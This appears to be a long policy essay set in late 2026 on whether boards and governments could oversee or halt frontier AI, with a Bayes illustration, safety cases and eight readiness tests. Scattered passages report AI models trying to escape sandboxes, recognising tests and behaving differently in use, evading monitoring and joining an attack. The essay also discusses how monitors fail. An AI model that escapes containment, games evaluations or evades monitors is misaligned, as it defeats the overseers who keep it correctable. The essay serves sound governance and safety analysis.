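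| White House accord and task force | 29 September and 4 October 2026 | Auditors report to the companies' boards | Nothing | Task force preparing its report |
| US export controls on models | Order of 12 June 2026 | Relied on a partner's demonstration | A licence requirement | Two models offline worldwide, then partly restored |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | What each government chooses to tell the other | Nothing | Talks at the November summit |

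### Which of the boards' weaknesses governments share

Governments, like the boards, depend on companies for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for AI, told journalists that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reports that she added that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

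Regulators can punish a company for hiding documents, which a director misled by managers cannot do. But they can't force a company to disclose what it hasn't noticed. If an official had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company might have given an honest but wrong answer. To get a more reliable one, the official would need her own staff or instruments inside the laboratory.

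Finding those people is hard because a government salary can't match stock in a frontier laboratory. In the spring, the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then changed its mind during his onboarding. Transformer reports that his replacement is Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Clayton has no background in technology either, according to AFP.

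Having AI researchers on staff matters more than having one in charge. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions while Clayton ran it, and that experience can help an agency that has to fight rich companies in court. The European Union's AI Office gets outside expertise from a panel of scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio. Such a panel can help officials interpret a test result, but it cannot replace full-time staff who work with the models every day.

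Hiring from the laboratories would bring in knowledge, but an official who hopes to work for a laboratory one day may be reluctant to anger it. Unlike a staff walkout, this reluctance would influence decisions gradually and in private. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and later joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Few people are better qualified for these jobs. There is no good evidence yet that the hope of working for a laboratory has made an AI regulator lenient.

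The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Technology companies reportedly spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $1.56 million of that, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million. Google and Meta put $10 million into a new super PAC to back what it calls pragmatic candidates for California's legislature, according to Transformer. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped fund, campaigned against candidates who wanted to regulate AI.

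The money seems to have bought less than its donors hoped, as Toner argued after the midterms. Supporters of AI safety rules also had a political group, Public First Action, which did not disclose all its donors. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but voters had many reasons to choose them, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI. The industry could also lose elections and keep its influence, because most lobbying concerns the wording of bills, which few voters follow. The evidence from 2026 suggests that money puts pressure on public bodies but did not determine their decisions as the threat of a walkout determined the decision of OpenAI's board.

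Rivalry between countries is a more serious problem. A government that made all its companies pause would fear losing ground to another country, much as a company fears losing ground to its competitors. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and on CNBC he rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

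States have sometimes restrained themselves during fierce rivalries. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Each side could detect the other's tests from a distance, which helped. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot. Two governments that wanted to stop would need a way to check this, and governments have not yet agreed on one.

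### Who could order a halt to training

Nobody can halt training across countries. People who think no institution is ready often say the same about companies, but that is too simple.

None of the Western bodies described above has a standing power to stop every laboratory in its territory from training. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, which would hurt its developer but would not stop a training run in Texas. SB 53 provides for fines. The FTC would have to win a case or negotiate a settlement with each company separately. The June order applied to one company and let it continue training, though it denied foreign employees access to the two models, which could have slowed research.

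China's government could probably stop its laboratories. Since 2023 its internet regulator has required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, and no Chinese company could openly defy the Communist Party's leaders for long. The United States would need an act of Congress to stop its laboratories on a firm legal footing. But in June the Commerce Department made two models unavailable worldwide in a single evening, using a rule that nobody had used for this purpose before. In a real emergency, a president might order laboratories to stop training on similarly weak legal authority, and the companies might obey while preparing a legal challenge.

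OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to remove its chief executive in 2023, but it could not make the decision last. The American government may have the opposite problem, with the power to make companies stop but no law that clearly specifies when it may do so or who must judge the evidence. Congress could pass such a law, which would be easier than giving a company's board power over people who can leave.

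Neither the United States nor China, though, can order a laboratory in the other country to stop. Chip restrictions come closest to control across borders. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, so it may struggle to replace the ones it cannot buy. But a chip shortage only makes training slower and more expensive, and does not let anyone monitor or stop it. An agreement could do more, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Without one, Washington could halt every American laboratory and still have no control over a foreign laboratory building superintelligence.

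## How much a few company disputes can prove

The weaknesses of public bodies lie in their own laws and staffing, and would exist even if OpenAI's directors had never dismissed anyone. The rest of the argument rests on a few disputes inside companies, most of them at OpenAI and most involving Sam Altman. It helps to ask why these disputes became famous and others did not before drawing a conclusion about human institutions from them.

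### Quiet successes and quiet failures

A halt that everyone accepts may be recorded only in an email, far less evidence than the thousands of pages of testimony from a dispute that ends in a lawsuit. The public learned from Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and might never have known without the trial. Google DeepMind and Meta have had no comparable trial, so similar delays there could have gone unnoticed.

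Unusual ownership can also work for a long time without attracting attention. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* gives the example of the Robert Bosch Foundation, which funds its projects with dividends from the Bosch group while a separate trust manages the voting rights. The article says OpenAI's founders could have kept control of their commercial company in a similar way. Instead, they left OpenAI with a board that was "set up to fail". Its outside directors had signed up to oversee a simple non-profit, three members had left and not been replaced, and the remaining founders were drifting apart.

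If that is right, OpenAI's board was a poor example of a board, and its defeat is weaker evidence about boards in general. But INSEAD Knowledge also argues that no group of six people has the range of experience needed to decide how fast such a technology should develop, an objection that would apply to a well-built board too.

Failures can also go unreported. Directors who expect to lose a fight with a chief executive may never start it, and an employee whose warning is ignored may say nothing in public. The famous cases are a poor sample because they are the ones that became public, but that doesn't mean the hidden cases are mostly successes.

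### Founders fall out everywhere

Founders often lose their jobs in companies that have nothing to do with AI. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year 40 percent still were, and fewer than a quarter led their company's initial public offering. According to Entrepreneur magazine's summary of Wasserman's later book, boards fired 73 percent of the founders who were replaced, and the rest left voluntarily. The summary also attributes 65 percent of start-up failures to problems between people, such as bad relationships and confusion over who decides.

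In Harvard Business Review's *What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder*, Michael Ewens and Matt Marx give a lower figure, estimating that about one-fifth of founders in venture-backed companies were replaced. They studied companies founded between 1995 and 2008 and counted a founder as replaced when a newcomer took over the founder's title. Their figure measures something different from Wasserman's because it covers founders in every executive post, while he counted only chief executives.

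Frontier laboratories are far from typical start-ups. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, cite a sample of more than 22,000 venture-funded companies in which only 0.39 percent ended up worth $500 million or more. But success may not protect a founder. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish start-ups and found, as predicted, that replacement was most likely at the worst and the best performers.

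Replacing a founder is not necessarily a sign of failure either. In the Danish data, companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. Ewens and Marx found that companies that replaced founders seemed to perform worse, perhaps because investors replace founders when a company is already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, they looked at 14 states that changed their rules on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining a rival. These changes affected how many outside executives a start-up could hire, regardless of how well it was doing. With this correction, they found that replacing founders improved performance.

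The departures of Musk, Amodei, Sutskever and Murati are not remarkable by themselves, and neither is a board dismissing its chief executive. Boards of ordinary start-ups often dismiss founders, usually with investors' support, and the dismissals hold. OpenAI's 2023 dismissal was unusual because it lasted less than a week, and the company's largest investor offered the dismissed founder a job. The comparison therefore makes the quarrels look less important and the failed dismissal more important.

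However, failed dismissals could be more common than this research suggests. A founder who defeats an attempt to remove him keeps his job, so a study of replacements would count him with the founders whom nobody tried to remove.

### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with how likely if it were false. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

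Suppose someone is 30 percent confident that institutions are ready to oversee superintelligence, and then a public quarrel breaks out at a laboratory. She thinks a quarrel is 50 percent likely if institutions are ready, because founders fall out at all kinds of companies, and 90 percent likely if they are not. Out of 100 possible worlds, institutions are ready in 30, and 15 of those have a quarrel. They are not ready in the other 70, and 63 of those have a quarrel. Institutions are therefore ready in 15 of the 78 worlds with a quarrel, so her confidence should fall from 30 percent to about 19 percent.

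Now suppose that instead of a quarrel, she sees an overseer use a power to stop something, without success. She thinks this failure is 10 percent likely if institutions are ready and 50 percent likely if they are not. It happens in 3 of the 30 ready worlds and 35 of the 70 unready ones, so her confidence that institutions are ready falls to 3 in 38, or about 8 percent.

| Evidence | Chance if institutions are ready | Chance if they are not | Confidence afterwards, starting from 30% |
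|---|---|---|---|
| A public quarrel | 50% | 90% | about 19% |
| A stop power fails when used | 10% | 50% | about 8% |
| A stop power holds when used | 90% | 50% | about 44% |
| A failed stop, chosen from the cases that became public | 53% | 91% | about 20% |

Quarrels are weak evidence because they are common either way. A failed stop is stronger, because a ready institution should rarely suffer one.

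The last row of the table shows the effect of selective reporting, assuming outsiders hear about every stop that fails but only a tenth of those that hold. If institutions are ready, 100 attempts produce 10 failures and 90 successes, and outsiders hear of all 10 failures but only 9 successes. If institutions are not ready, outsiders hear of 50 failures and 5 successes. Most known cases are failures either way, so a failed stop picked from the newspapers provides about as much evidence as a quarrel.

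This correction matters a lot for delayed releases, which a company can keep secret, but much less for the dismissal of a chief executive, which no frontier laboratory could hide. The 2023 dismissal is therefore closer to the second row than to the fourth.

Treating repeated quarrels as separate evidence can also mislead. Five independent quarrels would lower her estimate from 30 percent to about 2 percent. But the quarrels at OpenAI involved many of the same people, the same need for money and the same unusual structure. If they all had one cause, the five together are hardly stronger evidence than a single quarrel.

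The calculation also depends on which institution she has in mind. OpenAI's failed dismissal is evidence about boards that rely on the same investors and staff as the manager they want to remove. If she thinks the failure was equally likely whether or not the European Commission was ready, her confidence in the Commission should stay at 30 percent.

### A chief executive and a superintelligence

These examples are about controlling people. The fifth premise is that a superintelligence would be harder to oversee than the people who run a company, which is probably true in several ways.

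A chief executive knows more about the company than the directors do, but they can usually follow an honest explanation if they get one. A superintelligence might propose a drug, a chip design or a change to its own training that no person could assess in time. David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, said on American public radio that people will not be able to tell a system more capable than themselves exactly what to do, so "we need it to want to do the right thing" (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)).

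However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof that no human could have discovered. Robinson noted in the same interview that people can tell whether an answer is right in mathematics and coding, while good writing is much harder to judge. An overseer would also have to judge business strategy and public policy, which are probably closer to writing.

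A superintelligence would also be hard to stop if people depended on it. OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 because nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman. If an AI system did most of a laboratory's research, switching it off would be like losing the research staff overnight, so the board would face similar pressure even if no one made a threat. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the system too, they would press the board to keep it running.

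A chief executive trying to persuade a board can telephone a few directors over a weekend, whereas an AI system could talk to every director, employee and customer at the same time, with different arguments for each. But the AI system would leave better records. Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things, which colleagues could discover only by comparing notes. Investigators could search everything a model had written, provided the model could not alter the logs.

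Engineers, however, can test a model in ways that no board can test a chief executive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, in 1.5 percent of runs.

A model that passes every test can still fail in use. If it behaves well in 1,000 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such runs, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson warned that the latest models may understand that they are being tested and aim for a good score, then behave quite differently in use. If he is right, more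 tests of the same kind will not help.

Other AI systems can monitor a system after release. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of harmful actions and a system attempts ten. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Adding an equally accurate monitor whose errors are independent of the first's reduces this to about 10 percent. A second copy of the same monitor leaves it at 65 percent, because it misses whatever the first one misses. Monitors less capable than the system may fail to interpret its actions correctly, and equally capable ones need oversight themselves.

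Today's models are thus in some respects easier to oversee than a chief executive. That advantage disappears if models learn to recognise tests faster than researchers learn to disguise them, or if an important system becomes too disruptive to switch off. An overseer would also have to deal with both the superintelligence and the chief executive, since the chief executive would normally carry out an order to switch it off.

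### Institutions that learned from disaster

Someone who accepts that today's institutions are unready may still expect them to improve, because safety institutions have often become effective only after failures. Nuclear power and aviation are the usual examples.

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water. They misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, and studies found no detectable effect on the health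 of people nearby.

A presidential commission reported within seven months of the Three Mile Island accident and blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and the regulator's attitudes more than the equipment. Nine months after the accident, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced people from other plants to inspect each one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licences for almost a year. It then required better instruments and emergency plans and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. The companies spent much of the 1980s making the changes. Emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

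Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor set off software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and FAA officials did not fully understand what the software could do.

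The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and kept it on the ground for 20 months. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and pilots had to train for the problem in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about software that affects safety. Even after these reforms, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in mid-air in January 2024 because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that should have held it.

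Both examples support the claim that institutions can learn from failure. But both industries already had a regulator that could close a plant or ground a fleet, so the reforms strengthened existing oversight. Reactors and aircraft also stayed much the same during the reforms, whereas an AI laboratory may train a more capable model before anyone has finished investigating the last one.

### David Robinson's case for copying them

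David Robinson wants AI companies to adopt the habits of such industries before a disaster forces them to. He announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, after three and a half years there. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. He also led the writing of the current Preparedness Framework.

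He criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards. He thinks this worked well for chatbots. But he argues that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Asianet Newsable), and that the damage from each failure grows with the system's capability. He mentioned two of the 2026 incidents, the attack on Hugging Face and the September training run whose automatic shutdown did not work. He told Ezra Klein in an interview that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while training and releasing them (Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026)).

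According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. Robinson also believes that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that such systems make safe choices when nobody is watching.

The expertise for the first change already exists. Robinson wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He told WBOI that an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but other checks keep the mistake from becoming a disaster. He thinks government can make such redundancy an expectation.

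Redundant barriers protect better when they fail independently. If each of three barriers independently fails once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But if one mistake can disable all of them, they may fail together as often as once in 100 times. Three Mile Island shows the value of a separate barrier, since the containment building held even though the operators' errors destroyed the core.

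Unlike a reactor, however, an AI agent trying to get out might search for a gap in its containment, and after getting through one barrier it could use what it had learned against the next. Robinson himself asked what would happen if a model became better at getting out of a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. He said people would then have to rely on having built a system that does what they want even when they are not looking. He therefore asks for new science as well as better procedures, and nobody in the nuclear industry can supply that science.

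Robinson wrote many of OpenAI's safety procedures, so he knows them unusually well but is also criticising a system he helped to build. *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a commentary by Talking Points Memo, notes that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that he joined OpenAI sceptical of both the industry's promises and the gravest warnings. It suggests that he may have absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there, but argues that strict regulation makes sense whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the people building it are merely careless.

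OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training when it needs to. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson is still working out the details of how companies would put his proposal into practice.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it with enough control to change things. Robinson's essay argued that a severe enough AI failure might leave no chance for another round of improvements, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. Pennsylvania still had a regulator after Three Mile Island, and the FAA could still ground the 737 MAX after two crashes. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, any later reforms would have no effect.

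The usual answer is that weaker systems should misbehave first, in ways people can survive, and institutions can learn from those cases before a superintelligence exists. In 2026 this looked plausible. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring, and nobody has permanently lost control. OpenAI also learned something, since it noticed September's unauthorised access far sooner than its part in the July attack.

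Nuclear power and aviation also had earlier failures that people did not act on in time. In September 1977, 18 months before Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and no fuel melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that about 15 more would follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the aircraft. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

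AI companies would have to learn faster than that. If reforms took three years, the risk of a catastrophic loss of control in the meantime would be 15 percent by Paul Christiano's estimate. Slow learning would be dangerous even if the risk were much lower.

Small failures may also become harder to find as systems improve. A clumsy agent that breaks into a company's computers leaves traces that investigators can follow, but a more capable one might wait until it was unlikely to get caught. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that safeguards had improved or that systems had become better at hiding.

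## What would count as readiness

How fast institutions must learn depends on what they must be able to do, and by when. Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on that question until he resigned in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that being ready for AGI means being ready to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He applied this standard both to the companies and to the world that has to manage them, including through regulation. He concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

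Brundage distinguished whether institutions were ready now from whether they were on track to be ready in time. He said the second question depended on safety culture inside the companies, on how regulation changed their incentives, and on how hard it proved to make AI safe. He left it open, though he thought the gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

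Two years later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on the company's website that he was concerned "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. In the same month, as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano answered the question Brundage had left open, saying he did not think the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. These are well-informed people, but their judgments are hard to use without a test that would show when they are no longer true.

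### Ready for what, and by when?

Brundage disliked how the term AGI suggests a single threshold. An institution may be ready for one level of capability and not for the next. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a chatbot's weaknesses in a few hours, but that is little evidence that it could assess a model that designs its own successors.

Automating AI research would probably be the first capability to strain every overseer at once, because new models could then arrive much faster. Company forecasts of when this might happen, and of AI progress generally, change quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. Ten months later, according to Christiano, OpenAI predicted that AI might be able to do all AI research within 18 months,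 or by about March 2028. Christiano's own range runs from several months to several years.

Researchers outside this debate have given much later dates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Outperforming people at every task is harder than automating AI research. The answers are also three years old, and many of the same people might give earlier dates today.

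Suppose a country starts in December 2026 and needs three years to pass a law, hire inspectors and let them practise. It would be ready in December 2029. That would be 21 months after the automation of AI research if OpenAI's forecast is right, but about 17 years before the survey's middle date. Nobody knows which forecast is better, so the country can only estimate its chance of being ready in time. If the capability has a 40 percent chance of arriving within three years, that chance is 60 percent.

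Brundage once told effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, that forecasting might not be the best use of their time, because many of the policies worth adopting are much the same whatever date they forecast. He changed his mind when he concluded that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent. He also thought there was little time to set up entirely new institutions, so he wanted to see what governments could do with their existing legal powers.

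### The criteria on offer

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 sets the strictest conditions. It would lift a prohibition on developing superintelligence only after broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. But it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough or who would decide that scientists had reached it. A 95 percent threshold would let a tenth of experts keep the prohibition in place indefinitely, while a 60 percent threshold could end it over the objections of the people who best understood the danger. Neither scientific agreement nor public support requires an institution that could stop a system if the scientists turned out to be wrong.

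OpenAI's conditions have become broader. Das quotes the company as saying in 2025 that no one should deploy superintelligent systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". A company could obey that rule and still build such a system and use it in its own research. In September 2026 OpenAI added that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction, until it can be done safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company also said the decision to go ahead should depend on "informed democratic choices". The essay of 30 November extended the condition to building superintelligence at all.

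Those statements are about when to proceed, but OpenAI has also suggested what a developer should have to show. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its post of 28 September, argues that a company should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would amount to the kind of evidence-backed safety case that Altman called for the same month. Such a case might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training. That claim would rest on smaller ones, for example that the computers have no outside connection, that a monitor would notice an attempt to make one, and that staff could stop the run in time. A reviewer can then look for the claim with the weakest evidence.

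The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the evidence OpenAI has in mind. Developers should keep unalterable records of their agents' actions. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and decide in advance how often this can happen before it blocks further progress. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the company's internal use of a model or its release to customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

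*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares AI researchers' safety cases with the methods of older safety-critical industries and finds limitations in the AI versions. It works through a case about dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, did not know whether OpenAI's safety cases would be enough even if fully implemented, but thought they would be far better than what existed.

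By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from closed research to internal use, and another before its release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's internal advisory group may review these decisions and the Foundation's safety committee may oversee them. The word "may" suggests that neither body has to approve every decision.

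The threshold proposal in Pachocki's essay of 22 November goes further, because it would apply to every developer. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the essay asks developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold. To pass the first, a developer would have to show that it can reliably detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

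Perplexity, the proposed yardstick, would be hard for laboratories to use as a common measure. A perplexity of 4 means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. But the number depends on how long the pieces are. If another model predicts exactly as well but uses pieces twice as long, it gives each correct piece a chance of 1 in 16, and its perplexity is 16. Laboratories could correct for this difference, but they would still need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

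Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step, according to a TechCrunch report cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A model could become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, which is a good reason to use other evaluations as well, as OpenAI proposes.

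Hours before OpenAI published its essay, Dario Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and that authorities could block models that pose unacceptable risks. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Of these proposals, Amodei's comes closest to describing an overseer that can give orders, though a legislature would still have to create it.

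Christiano's standard, "externally verifiable behavior and results", would exclude perplexity figures that only OpenAI can calculate and promises that nobody can check. However, results come late and can be hard to interpret, since a laboratory that has never lost control of a model may have good safeguards or may have been lucky. Much of the behaviour that matters also happens in private, where outsiders cannot easily verify it.

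### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the nearest thing to a regular outside assessment. For the latest edition, published on 7 July 2026, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public data and what the companies told them, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

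Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No company earned an A in any category, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate". 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the red lines at which they had promised to stop development.

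The grades are useful for comparing companies but are a limited measure of readiness. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclosed. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit companies that publish their models openly. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so readers have reason to check the evidence behind each grade. Finally, the index assesses only developers, so a company could get an A for governance in a country where no public body could stop it.

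### Eight tests

The tests below are a synthesis, not an established standard. They are based on the four parts of oversight and on what went wrong or remained untested in the disputes at OpenAI and the incidents of 2026. Each test has a sign that people outside the institution could observe.

| Test | Sign that an institution meets it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Outsiders discover a serious incident before the company announces it | Improving: evaluators work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, by invitation |
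| Competence | The overseer's own staff can find the flaw in a weak safety case | A few strong teams, no agreed pass mark |
| Independence | Nobody who decides on a halt loses money or a job by ordering it | Weak inside companies, better in government |
| Authority to stop | A law or contract covers training and internal use as well as release | OpenAI's committee can halt releases; no Western public body has standing power over training |
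| Survival | A year after it stopped something the company wanted, the overseer has the same powers, members and budget | Unproven since OpenAI's board failed in 2023 |
| Speed | A binding decision comes before the next much more capable model is in use | Hours in an emergency, months or years under ordinary law |
| Reach | Competitors at home and abroad must stop too | Nobody can halt training in both the United States and China |
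| Public legitimacy | An elected body sets the limit in public, and people can challenge it | No such limit exists |

To be ready, an overseer must pass five of the tests: information, competence, authority to stop, survival and speed. Strength on one does not make up for failure on another. OpenAI's old board clearly had the authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, but it could not survive the decision. An average grade across the tests would therefore mislead. If an overseer had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each of the five when it mattered, its chance of passing them all would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, it would need about 99 percent on each.

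Oversight requires information and competence, and the minimum of each rises with the system's capability. Ten good engineers may be enough to check this year's safety cases but far too few to check those for a model that does the work of a thousand researchers.

Independence, reach and legitimacy are matters of degree. A director who owns a few shares may still order a halt. Reach matters much more when the nearest competitor is a month behind than when it is years behind. Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a laboratory built two much more capable models a year, his proposed waiting period would apply for four to six months of each year. The laboratory would lose less progress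 than that, because the waiting period would restrict only the use of those models to improve others, but the loss could still be a large part of a six-month lead.

Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead over China by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and ending remote access from there to data centres. American companies could then be careful without falling behind. He also argues that, within the United States, one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. By contrast, President Trump has used competition with China to argue for lighter rules.

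Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could apply the same rules to several companies sooner than a law could. It would contribute less to independent oversight, because it would judge the companies that founded it. Asianet Newsable notes that critics of Amodei's September proposals had a related worry, that tighter rules would give established companies more influence over the industry's standards.

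The test of public legitimacy is on the list because of the other danger Altman raised, the concentration of power. An overseer without legitimacy might still prevent a disaster, but whoever can stop every laboratory in the world has enormous power, and people who had no say in creating that power have good reason to resist it. Altman wrote in November, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced, that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI may become. No government has yet announced a vote, an assembly or a consultation on that question, and the chief executives who raise it can't settle it for everyone.

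### Working the speed test

Laws are slow, but the speed test must define how slow is too slow. One way to set that limit is to compare an overseer's delays with the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. To measure that length, researchers time skilled people on various tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a delay of *m* months multiplies it by 2 to the power of *m*/4. Illinois's AI law leaves roughly 18 months before its first required audits, which is 4.5 doublings, or a factor of about 23. If a model could do a day's work when the law passed, its successors could do about four and a half weeks' work by the first audits. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the factor would be about 6.

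| Delay | Length | Growth if tasks double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait before a new model helps to improve others | 14 days | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | 6 weeks, at least | 1.27 times | 1.15 times |
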